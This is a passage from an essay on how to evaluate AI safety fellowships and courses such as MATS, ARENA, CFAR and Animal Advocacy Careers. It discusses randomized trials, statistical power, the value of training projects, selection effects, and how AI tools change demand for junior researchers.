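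The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer thinking and better planning, had tried random admission on a smaller scale in 2012. At its first workshops it admitted 15 applicants at random and kept 17 as controls. A year later, CFAR reported no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise. Emotional stability (p = 0.002) and confidence in one's ability to solve problems (p = 0.007) had improved, but CFAR found no effect on a much larger number of measures.

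With so many measures, some are likely to look significant by chance. If the survey had 40 independent measures and the workshop affected none of them, at least one would reach p = 0.007 about a quarter of the time. At least two would do so about 3% of the time, but people who feel calmer also tend to feel more capable, so one fluke could easily have produced both results. CFAR staff said they had expected the trial to settle little and had meant it to suggest hypotheses for later tests.

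### After the trials

CFAR hoped to run a bigger trial if it could raise the money, but its next large study had no control group. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that random admission would have meant finding people who wanted to attend a workshop and then keeping them out for a year. CFAR instead surveyed 196 people about a week before their four-day workshop and again about a year later, when 135 (69%) replied.

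The study reports changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differed before the workshop. A rise of 0.3 would take an average person from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Use of good methods for tackling projects rose by 0.45, satisfaction with work by 0.36 and conscientiousness by 0.24. Income and hours worked didn't change significantly. As in the trial, most of the gains were in how people saw themselves and their work. But the share of participants in a romantic relationship, which an outsider could check, also rose, from 58% to 67%.

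Emotional stability and confidence rose again, but only by 0.13 and 0.16. A trial would need about 610 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.16, and the groups in CFAR's trial had 15 and 17. That trial could therefore have found significant effects on these measures only if the early workshops worked far better than the later ones or chance had exaggerated the benefit.

Without a control group, Keys had to look for other signs that the workshop had caused the changes. If participants had been improving steadily anyway, those who answered the second survey after 15 months should have improved more than those who answered after six, but they hadn't. Older participants also didn't score noticeably higher overall than younger ones. This is decent evidence against slow, steady growth, but people might sign up for a workshop when they have decided to change their lives. They would then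 improve quickly with or without it, and the improvement wouldn't depend on when they took the second survey. A before-and-after study of ARENA participants' jobs would have the same problem.

AAC also moved away from its trials. It had based a rough estimate of the course's impact in 2021 on them, but from 2022 it relied on interviews with participants who had since found jobs at effective animal charities. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) estimated that the course had produced five units of impact, where one unit is the value of making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average job at such a charity. This unit accounts for both the counterfactual and displacement. The interviews can capture how much one placement mattered, which a survey scale can't. But they depend on people's own accounts of what would have happened without the course, as MATS's surveys do, and they leave out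 anyone the course put off.

### Running a trial at a fellowship

AAC lost participants through random admission, because it turned away people it might have served. CFAR would have lost paying customers, since workshops cost $3,900 and were its main source of income apart from donations. An oversubscribed fellowship such as MATS, which rejects more than nine in ten applicants, would still fill its places, so a lottery would change only who gets them. Kidd's concern about giving mentors weaker fellows would remain, and applicants who lost the lottery would miss out on much more than an hour's advice.

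Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested that larger conferences hold a lottery to admit half of about 60 borderline applicants. Even if everyone replied to the follow-up, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 36 percentage points or more, for an outcome that half the applicants would reach without attending. If 42% dropped out, as in their survey, the gap would have to be about 48 points.

They also wanted to compare attendees with people who had been accepted but couldn't come, though one conference had too few such people. Fellowships could pool them over several years. However, people who turn down MATS for a job at an AI safety organisation are very different from those who turn it down because of a visa problem, so the fellowship would need to record each person's reason at the time.

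The CFAR study shows a simple way to check whether missing replies skew a survey's results. For the last two workshops, staff kept contacting people who hadn't answered until the response rate rose from 77% to 88% (42 of 48). The average improvement among these 42 was the same as among all 135 respondents, which suggests that the people who hadn't replied hadn't done much worse. MATS could follow up with a random sample of the alumni who didn't answer its survey, and it would learn more from 40 of them than from another 40 volunteers.

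The table shows the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that trials of various sizes could reliably detect if everyone replied. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Trial | Offered a place | Not offered one | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR workshops | 15 | 17 | 0.99 |
| AAC calls | 68 | 66 | 0.48 |
| AAC online course | 161 | 160 | 0.31 |
| MATS, one round | 120 | 63 | 0.44 |
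| ARENA, two groups of 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.72 |

Most of these trials would miss effects as small as the changes in the CFAR study, the largest of which was 0.45 standard deviations, even if the workshops had caused all of those changes. But ARENA's participants report gains in skill that are probably much larger. If their ratings have a standard deviation of two points on the ten-point scale, a trial with 60 people could detect an effect of about 1.4 points (0.72 standard deviations), roughly half of the average gain in each of the three main subjects. Such a trial could show whether the course teaches much more than people would learn in the same five weeks without it.

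ARENA could run that trial without rejecting anyone. It could accept 60 people for two consecutive courses, randomly choose who goes first, and give both groups the same coding test at the end of the first course. The second group would still be waiting for their course, so they would have more reason to reply than AAC's rejected applicants did. Some people couldn't be flexible about dates. The comparison would also end when the second group started, so it couldn't measure effects on careers.

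## What this means for research projects valued mainly as training

Some mentors supervise a beginner's research project mainly for what the beginner will learn from it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A beginner's project doesn't need to produce useful results.
2. Working on the project makes the beginner a better alignment researcher, or makes them more likely to become one.
3. The research they do later is worth the mentor's time and the money that the project costs.

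Anyone who accepts all three premises can reasonably fund a project without expecting anyone to use its results. The second premise depends on a training effect, which no fellowship has measured. The argument can also fail if the mentor had something better to do, or if the beginner later displaces someone equally good.

### Throwaway projects

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, and he has mentored 50 junior researchers. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, he advises newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each. He says they shouldn't worry about whether a question is important or original, and they needn't publish anything. He also tells them to spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong.

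Nanda tells beginners to get a question from a mentor or extend an existing paper, and to leave research taste for later, because taste takes much longer to acquire than the skill of writing experiments. Someone who writes an experiment soon finds out whether it runs, so they improve quickly, but a researcher may wait months to learn whether a question was worth asking.

This argument supports a few weeks of throwaway work, but most fellowships last longer. After those weeks, Nanda expects people to become more ambitious and encourages them to publish. In his 2025 call for MATS applicants, he wrote that his core goal was to teach people to do great research and that publishing was a bonus. He also wrote that his typical fellow publishes at least one paper at a top conference as joint first author, so in his part of MATS the two goals rarely conflict.

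MATS also takes a mixed position. Its aims include producing useful research as well as developing fellows' ability, preparing them for jobs and helping them found organisations. When it chose mentors for winter 2023–24, its first listed consideration was how far a mentor's research agenda would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and its fourth was research and mentoring experience. A programme that valued projects only as training would presumably look for good teachers first.

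Some funders rely more heavily on the training argument. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has argued that a three-month fellowship can change someone's career for a modest sum, and that alumni go on to train others. This argument doesn't depend on what fellows discover during the three months. The grantmaker also credited a fellowship with their start in the field. That testimony is sincere, but it has the same weakness as the founders' statements about MATS.

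### Doubts that short projects teach the right things

AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that short programmes push newcomers towards easy problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other, and finishes with small but concrete results. He keeps getting funding to continue, although Wentworth thinks that his work does nothing to solve the problems that matter.

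If this is how fellowships work, their published figures would not show it, because Bob has a paper and a career in the field. Alice has a career in the field too, but nothing to show for her project, even though she may have learned more from it. An organiser who valued projects as training would have to ask what each of them had learned, which a good mentor could do. Nanda says he often thinks well of researchers who publish a careful negative result, and poorly of those who oversell a positive one.

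Alice would still have a practical problem. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of MATS scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Nanda calls public research output the best credential a newcomer can have. A fellow may learn a lot from a project with throwaway results and still have a worse chance of getting a job than if they had done a duller project that ended in a paper.

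Wentworth has also tried training people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He thinks progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. On this view, a 12-week project can't turn a typical science graduate into the kind of researcher the field needs most, though it might prepare them to run experiments for someone else's agenda.

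Two later reviewers of Wentworth's essay disagreed with parts of it. One said that he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS scholars, and that researchers are often right to choose problems on which they can make progress. In the winter of 2023–24, 28% of scholars had a doctorate or were studying for one, which partly supports this reviewer. But Wentworth doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning gives people the same general technical skill as one in physics, so the figure is weak evidence against him. The other reviewer found his diagnosis insightful, but thought that people with well-developed research taste can do great work by following their curiosity.

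### What mentors give up

A project displaces other work its mentor would have done. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that time spent on one more scholar would have come out of their own projects. Those projects were often the reason MATS wanted them as mentors.

Some kinds of mentoring take little time. Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week over 12 weeks, which comes to nine hours per fellow. He describes his main role as lending them his research taste, which takes years to develop but little time to use. One remark in the second week could save a pair from spending a month on a dead end. He also has to choose the fellows and comment on drafts, so his total time per fellow is higher.

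However, a fellow's results are hard to interpret when they depend on a mentor's research taste. If Nanda picks the problem and spots the flaw in the experiment, his fellows can publish a good paper without having learned to do either. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 who had noticed this problem, and he reports that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

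Mentors benefit too, partly through help with their research. On average, the winter 2023–24 mentors estimated that their mentoring had improved by 18%. Better mentoring matters if supervisors are scarce, but this figure is another self-rating without a comparison group.

### Adding up the value

A project run mainly for training can produce useful results, bring in people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, bring people in sooner, make committed people better at their work, and show employers whom to hire. An invented example gives a rough size for each benefit.

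Ten fellows spend three months on projects. Eight enter the field afterwards, but six of them would have done so anyway, so the programme has added two careers, or one if half of the added careers displace others. The programme also gets the other six into the field six months sooner, which adds three researcher-years.

The table measures everything in years of work by an ordinary researcher and assumes that an hour of a senior researcher's time is worth five of a junior's.

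| Source of value | Assumption | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Direct results | Ten fellows work for three months at half the usual output | 1.25 |
| Extra careers | Two people, five years each | 10 |
| Acceleration | Six people, six months each | 3 |
| Skill of committed people | Six people are 5% more productive for five years | 1.5 |
| Information for employers | Eight hires, each saving 30 hours of senior time | 0.6 |
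| Mentors' time | 40 hours per fellow | −1 |
| Total | | 15.35 |

Direct results make up only 8% of the total, but how strongly this supports the training argument depends on the two extra careers, the row for which fellowships have the weakest evidence. If all eight would have entered the field anyway and the programme only sped them up, the total falls to about 6.9 and direct results make up 18% of it. If displacement cancels out one of the two added careers, the original total falls to about 10.4.

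Under the same assumptions, if the ten places cost $500,000, the cost is $62,500 for each of the eight placements but $250,000 for each of the two added careers. If one of those two people displaced an equally good candidate, the program added only one career, at a cost of $500,000.

### Choosing one project over another

The training argument can justify running a fellowship without justifying any particular project in it. Let R be the value of a project's results and T everything else that the project does for the fellow and the field. For two projects A and B,

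value of A − value of B = (R of A − R of B) + (T of A − T of B).

If both projects train people equally well, the second bracket is zero however large T is, and the better project is the one with the more useful results. Someone who prefers a project with weaker results therefore has to show that it trains people better than the alternative would.

In the invented example, T is about 1.4 researcher-years per fellow. Suppose A's results are worth 0.1 researcher-years and B's are worth 0.3. A is the better choice only if it does at least 14% more for the fellow than B (0.2/1.4). A well-designed exercise could easily do that, but there has to be a reason to believe it does.

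Programme-wide outcomes can't supply that reason. The 75% of MATS alumni who work in the field did many kinds of project, and the figure would be the same whichever kind had helped them most. Comparing the alumni of different mentors isn't much better, because the mentors chose different people. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda counts seven of his alumni who do interpretability research at frontier AI companies and two who lead research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. The record is impressive, but he picked those people from a large pool, and one of the seven works for him.

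Timing may have helped them too. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his own early success was mostly luck, because anyone who joins a tiny, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people. Some of his early fellows had the same advantage. He also noticed that his MATS scholars became much better within six months, and he attributes a good part of the change to better AI tools.

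Some projects plausibly teach more than others. Nanda's point about feedback favours small experiments over a single one that needs weeks of computing time. Teichman's interviewees wanted fellows to work in large shared codebases, where they would learn to coordinate with other engineers. For governance, they thought a placement in a congressional office or a think tank was far more useful than a policy project done alone. Employers know what new hires lack, so their opinions deserve some weight. However, Teichman did fewer interviews about governance, and none of these opinions is based on a test.

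Nanda's selection process comes close to a test of what a long supervised project adds to several short ones. About 32 people join a five-week online phase of short projects, which ends with a two-week sprint in pairs, and the best eight or so go on to a 12-week supervised phase. The test would be to compare their later careers with those of the other 24 or so, who had the same five weeks. Nanda considers his assessments of applicants "super noisy", which makes the two groups more alike and the comparison fairer.

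With eight people to compare with 24, however, such a study could detect only a gap of about 48 percentage points or more, and detecting a gap of about 20 points would take six cohorts. The 24 can also get research help without the supervised phase. In an earlier cohort, five people who missed that phase found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

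### If fellowships mostly select

Suppose nearly all fellows would have become equally good alignment researchers at about the same time without a fellowship. The fellowship would then amount to three months of research by promising people, and the best project would be the one with the most useful results. A mentor who gave a fellow a practice exercise would be wasting the fellow's time.

The programme might still be useful for finding these people, but it could do so more efficiently. Some of the organisations that Teichman interviewed suggested four-week work trials purely for hiring. These would produce little research, but employers could screen four to five times as many candidates. Replacing a 12-week programme for 120 people with four-week trials would only triple the number of candidates, to 360, so the rest of the gain would have to come from spending less time on each person during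 the trial.

Four weeks may be long enough to see whether someone writes good code and works well with the team. It probably isn't long enough to see whether they can set their own direction, since employers find even three months too short for that. Teichman also heard requests for longer trials and calls the two requests paradoxical, but employers may want different trials for different jobs.

Even 12 hours of research might be useful training. Applicants to work with Nanda spend about that long on a small research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. He has heard from rejected applicants who enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue a research career. If he is right about them, an unsupervised exercise with no stipend can have a training effect. A study comparing his near misses with the applicants he accepted would then understate the effect of the whole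 process, because both groups did the exercise.

### If they mostly train

If training explains most of the alumni record, practice projects are easier to defend, and the programme should change whom it admits. MATS wrote in its winter 2023–24 retrospective that it would rather reject a strong participant than admit a weak one. It believed most of its impact came from identifying and developing the few most promising applicants. That policy makes sense only if the best applicants also gain the most from training. Otherwise the programme should favour people who are further behind and learn quickly, and accept a lower placement rate.

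A project valued mainly as training should also teach whatever the field lacks most. According to Teichman, organisations can't take on many juniors because they don't have enough senior people to supervise them. Suppose a senior researcher has eight hours a week for supervision. If each junior needs four hours, the researcher can take two, and bringing in a third adds nothing to the field because nobody has time to supervise them. Training that halves the supervision each junior needs lets the researcher take four. A fellowship's training could therefore help its fellows' careers a lot and the field very little, or the reverse.

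Close supervision probably isn't the best way to teach independence. A fellow who chooses a bad question and discovers this alone may learn more than one whose mentor vetoes it on the first day, but is less likely to publish. Mentors have the best case for putting training ahead of results when deciding whether to veto a fellow's question.

### If the credential does most of the work

If a fellowship helps people's careers mainly through its name, it could give them almost any project and help them about as much. The field would gain, though, only if the name helped employers learn something about the fellows.

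Employers currently learn little from seeing that a fellow stayed on for the MATS extension, because MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. Teichman's interviewees learn most about a candidate from having worked with them or from a colleague they trust. They discount academic references because, as one put it, every professor says their students are brilliant.

They would like each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort, and employers would learn more from it than from a line on a résumé. But mentors' ratings of four separate qualities at MATS largely reflected one general impression, so employers might receive four scores that all measure how much the mentor liked the fellow.

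### Screening as a service to employers

One reply to the worry about selection came from a commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit, who pointed out that a programme that picks good candidates saves employers that work, even if it teaches the candidates nothing. Thomas-Walters agreed that this was valuable. Teichman's findings strengthen the point, since employers are short of the senior people who would have to interview candidates and train a bad hire.

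Mentors are usually senior people too, so the hours saved in hiring have to exceed the hours they spend mentoring. In the invented example, eight hires save 240 hours of senior time and mentoring ten fellows takes 400, so as a screening service alone, the programme would use 160 more hours than it saved. If mentors needed only the nine hours per fellow that Nanda spends in check-ins, mentoring would take 90 hours and the programme would save 150 overall.

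Selection also takes applicants' time. If 500 people each spent 12 hours on an application task, that would be 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to fill a few dozen places. Some would learn from the task, as Nanda intends. A standard application shared between programmes would save much of the time.

The right project for a mentor to set also depends on whether its benefit is screening or training. Candidates should all get the same task under the same conditions if the aim is to compare them fairly, as with the five-hour test that Anthropic and OpenAI give applicants to their joint MATS stream. A mentor who wants to teach should instead have each person work on whatever they are worst at. An original research project is imperfect for both purposes, because its success depends partly on whether the question had an answer.

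### Which roles are scarce

Junior researchers don't seem to be scarce. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. If three quarters of them found work in the field, as MATS alumni do, it would gain 1,500 to 1,900 people in one year. In its winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. The field must have grown since then, but if each supervisor can take three juniors, the new arrivals alone would need 500 to 600 supervisors.

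Either most of these fellows will have to work elsewhere, or the estimate counts some people more than once. Żurek herself doubts that other programmes keep as many people in the field as MATS.

Displacement can be low even when a job attracts many candidates. According to Żurek, some openings for operations staff attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom are good enough. A fellowship that produced one person who could do such a job would displace nobody. Żurek thinks that research fellowships may also turn away many promising people, since many accept fewer than 3% of applicants and some leave places empty. If so, some of the applicants whom fellows displace would have been just as good.

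Demand has also changed. In 2024, MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* found that small organisations wanted people with some experience who could run experiments on an established agenda, and that organisations with 10 to 30 staff also wanted managers and communicators. By late 2025, employers still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly, but most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. Teichman told a reader that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

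Fellowships are poorly placed to supply people for some of the scarce roles. According to *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, there is broad agreement that research isn't the most neglected career in AI safety, yet almost all entry programmes are for researchers. Engineers who build safety measures into a company's products need years of industry experience and practice they can get only inside the company, neither of which a three-month project elsewhere can provide. These companies therefore mostly move existing staff into the roles.

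Experienced people outside the field might fill some of the gaps, but many struggle to get in. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy and other fields called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. A programme that got ten such people into senior posts might add more to the field than one that trained a hundred juniors, because each senior hire could also supervise others.

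Supporters of junior fellowships can rightly answer that today's fellows will become mentors later. A shortage of supervisors would get worse if nobody trained beginners. But becoming a good supervisor takes years. If Kidd is right about how little time is left, most of today's fellows won't become senior researchers in time to ease the shortage. If there is more time, the case for junior training is stronger but the case for speed is weaker, so supporters can't fully rely on both.

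### When AI does the junior work

AI tools can already do part of a junior researcher's work, and this affects each kind of value differently. Some of the teams Teichman interviewed at frontier AI companies said that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and somebody had to rewrite later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with the research taste and strategic judgement to direct AI systems.

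This forecast comes from a small set of interviews, but it would change the calculation. Suppose a junior researcher's work is worth half as much after the first two years. A five-year career is then worth 3.5 researcher-years, and the two added careers in the example are worth seven instead of ten. The three researcher-years from acceleration keep their full value because they come at the start. The sooner automation arrives, the more a fellowship's value depends on acceleration.

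In the short run, language models should make fellows' projects more productive. Nanda lets applicants use them because he wants to know how well people will do research with the tools they would really have. He thinks language models often beat novices but struggle to beat experts. Beginners can therefore do more with these tools, but an employer can also use them to get much of a beginner's work without hiring one.

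Better tools also help people who study alone. Someone who can ask a model to explain a paper or find an error in their code needs a course less than a student did in 2023. ARENA's participants still say that structure and motivation matter, and access to an AI tutor doesn't necessarily make people study regularly. But taught courses will probably save people less time than they used to.

Senior researchers may also have less reason to mentor fellows. If they can hand an experiment to an AI agent, they have less need of a fellow to run it, so they get less in return for the hours they spend on a beginner's project. Their employers then have little reason to train juniors, even if they will want senior people later. A charitably funded fellowship could do the training instead, provided that it teaches judgement. Practising execution would still be useful for people who need it to learn what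 good work looks like, but a project that taught only execution would prepare them for jobs that employers expect to cut.

Programmes will have to guess which skills will last. Żurek would like to see more training in AI security, where employers want people and few programmes exist. She says the value of that training depends on how security work changes now that Anthropic's Mythos model can do some of it. She asks for someone to make a good forecast of how the work will change.
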